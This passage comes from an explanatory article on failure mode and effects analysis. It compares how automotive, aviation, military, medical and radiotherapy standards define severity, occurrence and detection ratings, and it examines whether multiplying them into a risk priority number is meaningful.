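The harm here falls mainly on the manufacturer, which may have to recall cars, pay a fine or stop selling. A car maker that uses one list for all its problems has reason to rank such a problem near the top, but a reader who takes severity as a measure of danger to the public will misread the 9.

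According to the FAA, the severity class of an aircraft system's failure does not depend on whether a regulation covers the system. Aircraft must have position lights and transponders, but their failures may be only minor. No rule requires an automatic flight system, but its failure can be catastrophic. The FAA can keep severity separate from regulation because a manufacturer must satisfy every applicable rule anyway to get its aircraft approved.

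Under the automotive scale, a new law can raise a severity rating without any change to the product. Since May 2018, US rules have required new light vehicles to show the driver an image of the area behind when reversing. A team selling the invented unit in the US could therefore argue that losing the parking image breaches regulations, and rate it 9 instead of 6. Its RPN would then rise from 120 to 180, above that of the failure to brake for a pedestrian. In a country without such a rule, the same fault would still be rated 6.

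### How the meaning of 10 and 8 moved

The handbook's severity ratings for harm to factory workers have changed twice since the 2018 draft. In the draft, long-term effects on workers' health, such as lung damage from years of breathing glue fumes, were part of level 10, and a breach of regulations inside the plant was level 9. In the handbook published in June 2019, the only risks to workers at level 10 were "acute" ones, meaning those that do their harm quickly. Chronic risks and breaches of regulations inside the plant were both at level 8.

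In their corrections of June 2020, AIAG and VDA deleted "acute" from level 10. They also removed chronic harm and in-plant breaches from level 8, leaving scrapped production, stopped assembly lines and lost vehicle functions. They listed no change to level 9. The glue fumes were thus a 10 in the draft, an 8 in the published handbook and a 10 again after the corrections.

The draft handbook recommended that managers review failures with a severity of 9 or 10 if their Action Priority was High or Medium. Fumes rated 8 would have fallen outside that recommendation. A company that rated its processes in 2019 would need to find every chronic harm to workers that it had rated 8 and rate it again. Scrap and stopped lines would also be rated 8 in the worksheets, so someone would have to read the description of each effect.

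## Occurrence: how often it happens

An occurrence rating records how often a team expects an event to happen, but documents differ on which event the rating covers. It may be a cause, such as a connector working loose, or the resulting failure mode, such as the loss of a parking image. In medicine it is usually the harm, which in this example would be an injury to someone standing behind the car.

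### Cause, failure mode and harm

Car makers rate occurrence separately for each cause of a failure. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), training material on the AIAG-VDA handbook, defines occurrence as the likelihood that a specific cause will arise within the design life and lead to the failure mode. The rating therefore depends on how finely the team divides the causes.

*Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a 2002 reference card, gives a 7 to a failure in 10 of every 1,000 vehicles and a 4 to a failure in 1 of every 1,000. Suppose ten equally common causes together make the steering fail in 10 of every 1,000 cars. A team that writes one row for the steering gives it a 7, while a team that writes a row for each cause gives ten 4s. A reader of the second worksheet would have to turn each 4 back into a rate and add the rates to find out how often the steering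 fails.

Neither worksheet shows how often anyone gets hurt. Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* has an invented row for a power-steering pump with the wrong fluid. Severity is 10 because hard steering could lead to an accident. The occurrence rating of 5 is for specifying the wrong fluid, and the row has no figure for accidents.

Makers of medical devices estimate the probability of the harm itself. ISO 14971, their risk management standard, illustrates this as a product of two probabilities:

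P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, in which someone is exposed to a hazard. P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. According to Outsourced Pharma (2021), people often wrongly assume that a hazardous situation always causes harm, which amounts to setting P2 at 1.

ISO's guidance on the standard, also published in an identical Indian edition as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), gives the example of a device with an insulated 220-volt wire under a cover. Four independent events must happen before anyone is exposed: the insulation cracks (1 in 100), it falls off the wire (1 in 10), the user turns the device on (1 in 10), and the user removes the cover (1 in 10). P1 is therefore 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. P2 is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death.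 The last column of this table uses the guidance's example five-level scale.

| Event | Probability | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation cracks | 1 in 100 | Frequent |
| User is exposed to the live wire | 1 in 100,000 | Occasional |
| User feels a shock | 1 in 1 million | Remote |
| User is burned | 1 in 10 million | Improbable |
| User dies | 1 in 100 million | Improbable |

The crack is a million times as likely as the death.

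ISO does not require manufacturers to split the probability of harm into P1 and P2. *Probability of Occurrence* (Randall, 2023) quotes Edwin Bills, who wrote in 2023 on a forum for regulatory professionals that the two terms began as a teaching device to show that the probability of a failure is not the probability of harm. When a manufacturer can estimate only one of them, the guidance allows it to set the other to 1. For the live wire, a manufacturer that knew P1 but not P2 and set P2 to 1 would overstate the risk of death a thousandfold. This does not matter if the overstated risk is still negligible.

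### The denominator

A frequency also needs a unit. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists probability per use, per device, per hour of use and within a population as options, but its example scale has no unit, so the manufacturer must supply one. The choice of unit can move a risk several levels on the scale. Suppose the 1 in a million chance of a shock is per use, and people use each device 10,000 times before scrapping it. About 1 device in 100 will give someone a shock, so a risk rated "remote" per use would be rated "frequent" per device.

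Factories count defects per part made. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* gives an occurrence rating of 1 to a process that produces one bad part in a million. But a car may have 500 connectors, and if one connector in a million is bad, about one car in 2,000 has a bad connector.

Aviation usually measures occurrence per flight hour, which is awkward for failures that can happen only at one point in a flight. If a landing gear has a 1 in 100 million chance of jamming at each landing, the rate is 1 in 100 million per flight hour on one-hour flights but 1 in a billion on ten-hour flights. The gear could therefore meet the limit for catastrophic failures on a long-haul aircraft but exceed it tenfold on a commuter aircraft.

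For analysts without failure rates, MIL-STD-1629A, the 1980 military procedure, rated each failure mode by its share of the item's own failures. In the levels as reproduced by PTC, a software company, a failure mode is "frequent" if it accounts for more than 20% of the item's overall probability of failure. If a pump fails twice per million hours and leaks make up 30% of its failures, its leaks are "frequent", even though they occur less than once in a million hours. The levels show which way an item is most likely to fail, but they can't show whether one pump fails more often than another.

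Hospitals often rate occurrence by how much time passes between failures. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* rates a failure 10 if it happens more than once per eight-hour shift, 7 if it happens weekly, and 2 if it happens every six years. Staff can estimate these frequencies from memory, but a ward with twice as many patients will get higher occurrence ratings for equally careful work.

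### Levels defined by a rate

For decades the car industry defined occurrence levels as failure rates. The table compares three versions of the scale. *Failure Effects and Resolution of Modes*, by Selvan, Jegadheesan and colleagues, reprints the oldest as the traditional scale. The second comes from the 2002 reference card, and the third comes from the fourth edition of AIAG's manual, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008).

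| Rating | Traditional | 2002 card | 2008 manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 or more | 1 in 10 or more | 1 in 10 or more |
| 9 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| 7 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 |
| 5 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
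| 2 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million or fewer |
| 1 | 1 in 1.5 million or fewer | 1 in 100,000 or fewer | Prevention has eliminated the failure |

A failure in one car in 2,000 rates a 4, 3 or 5, depending on the column. The invented team's rating of 5 for a loose camera connector could mean 250, 200 or 50 failures in 100,000 cars. The older scales are still in use. *Managing uncertainty of expert's assessment in FMEA with the belief divergence measure*, from 2022, includes the traditional one.

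All three scales are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the frequency, but the factor varies from step to step. The traditional scale covers 750,000 to 1 in nine steps, so equal steps would each be a factor of about 4.5 (the ninth root of 750,000). Its actual steps grow from 1.5 at the top to 10 at the bottom. Equal steps would be a factor of 2.8 on the 2002 card and 4.2 on the 2008 scale between ratings 2 and 10, but the actual steps on both are factors of 2 to 10. On the 2008 scale, a fix that takes a cause from 9 to 8 makes it 2.5 times rarer, and one that takes it from 4 to 3 makes it ten times rarer. This unevenness matters when teams multiply or add ratings.

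The intensive-care scale is more evenly spaced. Once a shift is 3 times as frequent as once a day, which is 3 times as frequent as once in three days. Every step down to once in six years lowers the frequency by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.3.

Sectors also rate the same failure frequency differently. On the radiotherapy scale in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a failure that happens more than 5% of the time is rated 10, described as "failures inevitable". On the traditional car scale, 5% is rated 7.

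The US military's MIL-STD-882E has six probability levels: frequent, probable, occasional, remote, improbable and eliminated. Its main table defines them in words, both for one item over its life and for a whole fleet. An appendix gives example figures, in which "frequent" begins at 1 in 10. "Probable" and "occasional" each cover a factor of ten, but "remote" runs from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million. A contractor could therefore make a hazard near the top of the remote range 900 times rarer without changing its level.

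The verbal definitions also fit badly with the example probabilities. An "occasional" event is defined as "likely to occur sometime" in the life of an item, but its example probability is below 1 in 100.

Aviation has the strictest limits. FAA guidance restricts catastrophic failure conditions to one in a billion flight hours ("extremely improbable"), hazardous ones to one in 10 million ("extremely remote"), and major ones to about one in 100,000 ("remote"). Minor ones may be "probable", or more frequent than one in 100,000.

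Regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which allows each about one occurrence per billion flight hours.

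The main advantage of a rate is that a company can check it against warranty claims or incident records. A limit of one in a billion per flight hour is too low to check this way, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Manufacturers instead calculate such rates from the failure rates of parts, and the accuracy of the result depends on whether the parts fail independently, as they assume.

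A new product has no failure records, and some failures may never have a usable rate. According to ISO's guidance for medical devices, expert judgment expressed in words is preferable to a highly uncertain number. The guidance also notes that experts have no agreed way to estimate the probability of systematic faults, such as software failures or a design error that causes a failure every time the same conditions recur. Under the guidance, manufacturers who cannot estimate the probability of harm should judge the risk by severity alone.

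### Levels defined by evidence

With the 2019 automotive handbook's standard table for designs, the team judges how new the design is and how well the prevention controls work, and the table contains no rates. Prevention controls are the design rules, standards, simulations and calculations that should keep the cause from arising. This is a shortened version of the table as Omnex reproduces it.

| Rating | Experience with the design | Prevention controls |
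|---|---|---|
| 10 | New technology that nobody has used before | None, or unable to predict performance in the field |
| 9 | First use of an innovation within the company | Not aimed at the specific requirements |
| 8 | First use of an innovation in a new application | Not a reliable indicator |
| 7 | New design based on similar technology | Limited indication of performance |
| 6 | Similar to earlier designs, but used differently | Some ability to prevent the cause |
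| 5 | Small changes to a proven design | Some indication of performance |
| 4 | Almost identical design, briefly in the field | Indicate that the design probably conforms |
| 3 | Small changes to a known design, tested in comparable conditions | Predict that the design conforms |
| 2 | Almost identical mature design, long in the field | Give confidence that the design conforms |
| 1 | Cause is impossible by design | Have eliminated the failure |

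A team can rate occurrence by whether the company has used a material before, and can do this before anyone has built a prototype. An auditor can check that answer against company records, which isn't possible with an engineer's guess of "one in 10,000" for an untried part.

The disadvantage is that the rating no longer measures frequency. Omnex tells trainees that the number is relative and may not reflect the actual likelihood. A connector that has worked loose in one car in 50 throughout ten years of production would rate a 2 by the experience column. The controls column suggests a higher rating, because nobody can be confident in a part with that record, but the table gives no failure rates to show how much higher. The handbook also has an alternative table based on incidents per thousand vehicles, which may work better for a company with good records.

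The table also favours old designs over new ones. If the hypothetical team replaced its camera connector with a better type that the company had never used, the occurrence rating could rise from 5 to 9 until tests brought it down. Originally, validation tests could lower only ratings from 7 to 10, but AIAG and VDA now allow them to lower any rating, according to the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), a bilingual edition of the handbook's corrections. AIAG and VDA also deleted a second alternative table, based on predictions of failure over time.

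### When nobody knows

In the 2018 draft of the handbook, VDA QMC gave a 10 both to occurrence that was "extremely high" and to occurrence that "cannot be determined at this time". The published design table has only the label "extremely high", but it still describes a 10 as a technology without any operating experience, which means the frequency is unknown. The draft's separate table for faults that a car monitors while driving also gave a 10 to a frequency that was either unknown or known to be unacceptably high.

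Rating an unknown cause as the worst case is cautious. ISO's guidance allows setting an unknown probability to 1 for the same reason. If unknown causes got a middle rating of 5, a team could keep its ratings down by not investigating.

An occurrence rating of 10 can mean that a cause is known to be frequent or that its frequency is unknown, and the two call for different work. If a sensor is known to fail in one car in five, the company needs a new sensor. If nobody has fitted the sensor to a car, the company needs a test, which may show that the sensor is excellent. The rating would then drop from 10 to 3 with no change to the product, and a manager who counts falling ratings as safety improvements would mistake better knowledge for a safer product. In a very new product, most causes may be rated 10, so the ratings don't help to rank them.

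A worksheet can avoid the problem by adding a mark to the rating, such as "10U" for unknown. ISO's guidance suggests recording a broad range for the probability, or an upper limit.

### Exposure classes in ISO 26262

The frequency rating in ISO 26262 applies to the driving situation, not the fault. For a headlight failure, the team rates how often drivers are on unlit roads at night. The rating has five classes, which a team can define by how often the situation arises or by its share of driving time.

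| Class | Probability | How often the situation arises | Share of driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | Too unusual to consider further | Not specified |
| E1 | Very low | Less than once a year for most drivers | Not specified |
| E2 | Low | A few times a year for most drivers | Under 1% |
| E3 | Medium | Once a month or more for an average driver | 1% to 10% |
| E4 | High | On almost every drive | Over 10% |

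The two definitions can give different ratings for the same situation. Drivers reverse on almost every trip, so reversing is E4 by frequency. But ten seconds of reversing in a 20-minute trip is 0.8% of the time, so it is E2 by duration.

Whether to rate a driving situation by its share of driving time or by its frequency depends on how the fault leads to harm. If a parking camera is dangerous only when its image freezes during the manoeuvre, the share of time spent parking matters, because the fault has to occur in the ten seconds the manoeuvre takes. If the camera froze last week and the driver hasn't noticed, the next manoeuvre is dangerous, so how often the driver parks matters.

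Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues that switching from one definition to the other can change the score entirely. Krisper also objects that the boundaries between classes are unclear. E2 refers to the "great majority of drivers" and E3 to the "average driver", so something that happens six times a year could be either. The class helps determine the safety level the standard requires of the electronics, and by Krisper's account, dropping from the strictest level to the next can halve the development effort, so companies have a financial reason to argue for the lower class in borderline cases.

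### What "remote" means

Many scales label their levels with words, and the same word can have very different definitions.

| Document | "Remote" |
|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 over an item's life |
| MIL-STD-1629A | 0.1% to 1% of the item's overall probability of failure |
| FAA guidance | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| ISO's medical device guidance | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000, with a unit the manufacturer chooses |
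| 2002 automotive card | 1 in 100,000 vehicles or fewer |

People interpret such words differently even when they share a definition. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this with reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns fixed meanings to its probability words. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%.

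In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por had 223 volunteers read sentences from the reports and estimate the probabilities the authors had in mind. The estimates were closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended, and they varied widely between readers, partly in line with their views on climate change.

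In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Some participants could look up the official definitions, while others saw the numerical range next to the word in each sentence. Readers again interpreted the probabilities as too close to 50%, but those who saw the numbers came closer to the intended meanings and distinguished the terms better. The pattern was much the same in every sample.

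The participants were members of the public reading about the climate, and engineers who use one scale every week may do better. The probabilities were also far larger than those in most failure analyses, where people may disagree over whether a probability is one in 10,000 or one in a million. Still, the finding suggests that defining the words in a company manual is not enough and that the numbers should be printed beside them on the worksheet. ISO's guidance for medical devices similarly describes numerical ranges that do not overlap as a particularly effective way to define the levels.

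## Detectability: whether it is caught in time

The detectability scale is reversed, so a 10 means that no control will catch the failure. A rating is hard to interpret without knowing who is supposed to catch the failure and before what event. An engineer may find a fault years before anyone buys the car, while a driver may notice one a second before a crash. The car industry rates these cases separately.

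| Who or what catches the failure | Before what | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers testing the design | The company releases the design for production | Detection (D) in a design FMEA |
| Inspectors or machines in the factory | The part leaves the plant | Detection (D) in a process FMEA |
| The car's own monitoring, sometimes with the driver's help | The fault leads to harm | Monitoring (M) in a supplement to the AIAG-VDA handbook |
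| The driver or someone else on the road | A dangerous situation ends in injury | Controllability (C0 to C3) in ISO 26262 |

The invented worksheet for the driver-assistance unit mixes two of these. The detection ratings for the pedestrian brake (3) and the parking camera (4) are for tests of the design, but the rating for the chime (8) is for a check on the production line. Companies normally keep separate worksheets for designs and processes, partly to avoid this mixing.

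Other industries define detectability in other ways. *A method for failures grouping and priority ranking case study*, about a gas compression plant, raises the score with the expertise needed to find the cause. The score is lowest when people can see, hear or smell the problem and highest when the plant must call in the manufacturer. A compressor that stops with a loud bang could therefore get the worst score if only the manufacturer can explain why. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* defines detection, for people working beside robots, as noticing a failure before a hazardous situation arises. A 7 on its scale means people often notice only after a near miss or once the situation is dangerous.

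### Testing a design before release

In the 2018 draft of the automotive handbook, VDA QMC based the detection levels for designs on how far a company can trust a test and when it runs the test. A 10 means there is no test, or the test cannot detect the failure. A 9 is for a general test not designed to find this failure, such as driving prototypes for a month.

Levels 8 and 7 are for uncertain procedures that engineers run after technical release, the point at which the company approves the design. The procedure is new at level 8 and a modified version of an existing one at level 7. Levels 4 and 3 are for proven procedures run before technical release. Suppose a team has vibration-tested the same camera connector for an earlier car. The rating is 3 if the new car will shake it in the same way and 4 if the conditions of use are new. A computer simulation that closely matches physical tests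 can be rated 2.

Timing matters because engineers can change a drawing cheaply before release but may have to replace production tools afterwards. A late test can find as many faults as an early one and still get a worse rating. The design rating therefore reflects both how likely a test is to find a fault and how useful finding it will be.

### Inspecting parts before shipment

For manufacturing, VDA QMC's draft gives a 10 when there is no method of finding the fault, a 9 when some of the parts are audited at random, and an 8 when workers look, feel or listen for bad parts further down the line, using a method whose ability to detect them is uncertain. It gives a 2 when equipment at the workstation detects the error that would cause the fault and prevents the bad part from being made.

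Rating random audits at 9 makes sense for isolated faults. If inspectors check one part in ten, they will miss at least 90% of isolated bad parts, however careful they are. But if a worn tool is spoiling a fifth of the parts, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one bad part (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The factory can then stop the line and hold back the rest of the batch.

Level 1 applies when the factory physically cannot make the bad part, for instance because a connector fits only one way round. Such a connector prevents the error, which leaves nothing to detect. It would also earn the lowest occurrence rating, so the team can count one feature in both ratings.

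### Monitoring a car in use

A test before sale can't catch a fault that develops on the road. For these faults, the handbook has a supplement that replaces occurrence with the frequency of the fault (F) and detection with monitoring (M). This is a shortened version of the monitoring scale in VDA QMC's draft.

| Rating | What happens when the fault arises |
|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing detects it, or nothing detects it in time |
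| 9 | Monitoring almost never detects it, and the response may be too late |
| 8 | Monitoring detects it in very few operating conditions, and the response may be too late |
| 7 | The system or driver has a low probability of detecting it or responding in time |
| 6 | The system or driver detects it and responds in many conditions |
| 5 | The system or driver detects it and responds in very many conditions |
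| 4 | The system or driver detects it and responds in most conditions |
| 3 | The system detects it automatically and responds in time with high probability |
| 2 | The system always does so in all relevant conditions |
| 1 | The system always does so in any condition |

A control that relies on the driver can't be rated better than 4 on this scale. The wording of levels 6 to 4 is vague, because "very many" conditions could be more or fewer than "most" of them. The handbook refers teams to an annex of ISO 26262 for working out how effective their monitoring is.

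"In time" means within the fault tolerant time interval. In their June 2020 corrections, AIAG and VDA define this as the minimum time a malfunction can last before a hazardous event occurs, if no safety mechanism acts. The handbook originally gave the maximum time, which would have allowed a team to design for the slowest accident instead of the fastest. It also used the name "fault handling time interval", which normally means the time the system takes to detect a fault and respond, so a team would have been comparing the system's response time with itself.

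Suppose a fault makes the invented unit brake hard on a clear motorway. Braking for under 300 milliseconds only jolts the car, but if it lasts longer, the car behind could hit it, so the fault tolerant time interval is 300 milliseconds. A monitor compares the brake command with a second sensor every 100 milliseconds. It waits for several mismatches in a row before releasing the brake, so that it doesn't react to a single stray reading. Releasing the brake takes another 50 milliseconds. The total time from fault to release varies because the fault can start at any point between two comparisons.

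| Mismatches required | Time from fault to release | Released in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 to 250 ms | Always |
| 3 | 250 to 350 ms | About half the time |
| 4 | 350 to 450 ms | Never |

The version that waits for four mismatches detects every such fault but still rates 10, because it does so only after the driver behind has collided. The version that waits for three is harder to rate, because the draft's descriptions of late responses at levels 7, 8 and 9 could all apply. Waiting for more mismatches would reduce false alarms, so engineers have a reason to make the monitor slower.

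Monitoring of this kind finds broken parts and contradictory signals. In the worksheet's failure A, the camera and the computer are both working but the software discards a faint camera reading, so the car may have nothing to detect. An AI model can also give a wrong answer without producing a fault that this monitoring would detect.

### What people on the road can still do

If the car does not deal with the fault, someone may still avoid the harm. ISO 26262 uses four controllability classes to rate this, and teams assign them before they design any monitoring. ISO's guidance gives approximate percentages for three of the classes.

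| Class | Meaning | People able to avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Not specified |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

Controllability depends on what people can do as well as what they notice. A driver whose steering locks at high speed knows it immediately but can do little about it, so the event is C3. The person who has to react may also be outside the car, such as the driver behind when the invented unit brakes for no reason.

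Testing can support a C2 rating more easily than a C1. Under ISO's guidance, a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope is suitable evidence for C2. If only 85% of drivers could cope, 20 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰), so the test shows with about 95% confidence that at least 85% can. That is slightly below the 90% in C2's definition. To show the 99% required for C1 with the same confidence, a company would need to test about 300 drivers with no failures.

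### Percentages and diagnostic coverage

Some organisations attach percentages to detection ratings. The traditional car industry scale that Selvan and colleagues reprint divides the probability that a defect reaches the customer into nearly equal steps. A 1 means 0 to 5%, a 2 means 6 to 15%, and a 10 means 86 to 100%. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* also uses equal steps, but its percentages are the share of failures detected, from under 10% (rated 10) to over 90% (rated 1).

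Radiotherapy has a much stricter scale, from Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. A 1 means at most 0.01% of failures go undetected throughout a patient's treatment. The limit rises to 0.2% for a 2, 0.5% for a 3, 1% for a 4, 2% for a 5, 5% for a 6, 10% for a 7, 15% for an 8 and 20% for a 9, and anything above 20% is a 10.

Task Group 100 also rated detection as if the clinic had no specific quality checks, to decide where checks were needed. A car maker, by contrast, rates the controls it already has. Even within radiotherapy, *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that studies used different scales and definitions, and warned against analysing their published ratings.

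Engineers who design electronic safety systems use a percentage directly. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* gives the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for such systems, as the reduction in the probability of dangerous hardware failures that comes from automatic diagnostic tests. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is

λDU = λD × (1 − DC)

where λD is the rate of all dangerous failures and DC is the diagnostic coverage. If a controller has one dangerous failure per million hours and its tests detect 90% of them, 0.1 per million hours remain undetected. Raising coverage to 99% cuts the remainder to 0.01.

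The final draft of the standard's first edition defined low, medium and high coverage as 60%, 90% and 99% (IEC, 1999). The table shows how controls with these coverages, and one that misses a quarter of failures, would rate on the three scales.

| Share missed | IEC 61508 coverage | Traditional car scale | Intensive-care scale | Task Group 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Low | 5 | 4 or 5 | 10 |
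| 25% | Between low and medium | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 10% | Medium | 2 | 1 or 2 | 7 |
| 1% | High | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A control that misses a quarter of failures rates well on two of the scales and gets the worst possible rating on the third. The equal-step scales also give very good controls the same rating. On the traditional scale, a control that misses 1 failure in 100 and one that misses 1 in 10,000 both rate 1, although the first lets through 100 times as many failures.

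Diagnostic coverage measures only how well automatic tests detect dangerous hardware failures, so it excludes detection by inspectors and drivers. The IEC standard also limits the coverage a designer can claim and sets a maximum for each diagnostic technique. For a sensor, low coverage requires tests that detect a signal stuck at one value, and medium or high coverage requires tests that also detect drift and oscillation. The automotive tables for D have no such limits.

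Similar terms can mean different things. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* counts failures that safety mechanisms "control" as well as those they detect. Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, defines *fault coverage* in a 2015 entry as the proportion of faults that can be detected under given conditions, which a reader could take to mean that every fault counts equally. Suppose a circuit can fail in ten ways, one of which accounts for half of its failures. Tests that detect the other nine find 90% of the kinds of fault but only 50% of the failures.

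The third edition of this part of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. The IEC (2025) draft kept diagnostic coverage in its own annex and added requirements for diagnostic functions. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC (2026).

### Measuring how much a check misses

Teams usually estimate detection from experience, because nobody has a record of the failures that everyone missed. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, found a way to estimate the missing number when a clinic performs the same check twice. Let N1 be the number of errors caught by the first check, N2 the number caught by the second, and E the probability that a single check catches an error. The second check sees only the errors that the first one missed, which leads to

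E = 1 − N2/N1

In Kim and colleagues' radiotherapy clinic, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two, so E is 1 − 2/8, or 75%. Two checks together miss 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6% of errors, which is a D of about 6 on Task Group 100's scale. The estimated total is 8/0.75, or about 11 errors, so about one probably got past both checks. A national panel's consensus rating for the same failure was 4.7, or about 2% missed. With so few errors, Kim and colleagues did not consider the two ratings inconsistent.

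The calculation assumes both checks are equally good. If the second physicist is less thorough, N2 will be too small and the checks will look better than they are. The same happens if both physicists tend to overlook the same kind of error.

Results from other clinics vary widely. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis in which reviews of treatment plans caught 38% of the errors that reached them, a D of 10. In another clinic, a second review found no errors, which implies a D of 1.

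Percentages also let a team calculate the effect of a new check. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* assumes that a very effective check still misses 20% of the failures that previously went undetected, and that a moderately effective one misses 50%. If a clinic now misses 20% of cases of a certain failure (D = 9), a very effective check would reduce the share missed to 4%, or a D of about 6. A moderately effective one would reduce it to 10%, or a D of 7. The 20% and 50% came from a consensus among the researchers, so the result is still a judgment, but other people can check the arithmetic.

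### Whether to rate detection at all

The argument for a detection rating is that failures nobody notices do most of the harm. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of faulty part, each at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Inspectors catch 99% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Customers then receive 1 in 100,000 of the first and 90 in 100,000 of the second, so the second fault needs attention sooner even if both are equally severe. In that case, an analysis using only severity and occurrence would rank them equally if occurrence meant how often the factory makes each faulty part.

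If occurrence means how often someone is harmed, the estimate already reflects how often the problem is caught, so a separate detection rating counts this twice. Suppose the tube of a drug pump blocks once in 1,000 uses and the alarm fails to sound in 1% of these cases. A blockage then goes unnoticed once in 100,000 uses. A team that gives this a low occurrence rating, and then a low detection rating because of the alarm, counts the alarm twice and makes the risk look smaller than it is.

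Critics also object that the rating rewards inspection over prevention. Cutting detection from 8 to 2 lowers the RPN by the same factor as cutting occurrence from 8 to 2. On the traditional scales that Selvan and colleagues reprint, the occurrence change makes the failure almost 19,000 times rarer (from 1 in 8 to 1 in 150,000), while the detection change cuts the share of failures that reach customers only about sevenfold. The factory also has to keep paying for the inspection and for the parts it rejects.

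This objection depends on the scales. On Task Group 100's scales, the same two changes reduce the frequency by a factor of 100 and the undetected share by a factor of 75, so the RPN treats them much more fairly. The handbook's Action Priority table also reduces the problem, by giving detection little weight.

A team can also choose to consider prevention before detection. Rassiah, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, used Task Group 100's scales to write a checklist for radiotherapy plans. Before adding an item, they considered whether a simple workflow change could make the error less likely, then whether software could detect it. For example, they used the planning software to calculate the radiation dose setting for one type of treatment instead of calculating it manually, and removed that error from the checklist. The new checklist had 12 items,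 down from 24 on the old one.

A detection rating can also be circular when the analysis is used to choose tests, because the chance of catching a failure depends on which tests the clinic keeps. For *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a*, 25 physicists still rated severity, occurrence and detectability for the routine tests of radiotherapy machines.

MIL-STD-882E has no detection rating. Its probability levels describe how likely the mishap is, so a working warning device lowers the probability. The Department of Defense also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Contractors should first try to eliminate the hazard by design, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices. Warning devices come fourth, ahead only of signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For software, the department does consider detection separately. It classifies functions partly by whether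 an independent safeguard or a person has time to detect a problem and intervene.

Under ISO 14971, an alarm on a drug pump can lower the probability of harm, but it doesn't get a separate detection rating. The standard also ranks safe design above protective measures such as alarms, and both above warnings in the instructions. A device maker may still use an FMEA with detection ratings to find weak points, but it needs a separate estimate of the probability of harm for its risk management file.

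ICH's guideline Q9(R1) for medicines, which makes rating detection optional, lists better detection as one way of controlling risk. Its glossary defines detectability as the ability to discover a hazard, so high detectability is good, whereas a high detection rating in FMEA is bad. Elsewhere the guideline refers to detecting the harm. A laboratory test that finds a contaminated batch before release detects the hazard, while doctors' reports of sick patients detect the harm, too late for those patients.

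## Multiplying or adding the ratings

After rating severity, occurrence and detection, a team still needs to rank the failure modes by priority. Most teams do this by multiplying the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN). Critics say the product is meaningless, and since 2018 IEC 60812 has also offered a sum, the alternative risk priority number (ARPN). Whether either calculation makes sense depends on what one step on each scale represents.

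### The argument against the product

The argument has three premises:

1. The ratings are ordinal, so they show only which level is worse.
2. Any relabelling that keeps the levels in order records the same judgments, so it is as valid as the original labels.
3. Relabelling can change which of two products is larger.

If all three are true, the order of the products partly reflects someone's choice of labels.

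An example illustrates the third premise. Suppose the chime in the invented driver-assistance unit starts to rattle more often, and its occurrence rating rises from 5 to 6. Its RPN is now 3 × 6 × 8 = 144, which puts it ahead of the failure to brake for a pedestrian, at 10 × 4 × 3 = 120. Now suppose severity level 9 is renumbered 15 and level 10 is renumbered 20, while levels 1 to 8 keep their numbers and every level keeps its description and place in the order. The chime stays at 144, but the braking failure rises to 240, so their order reverses.

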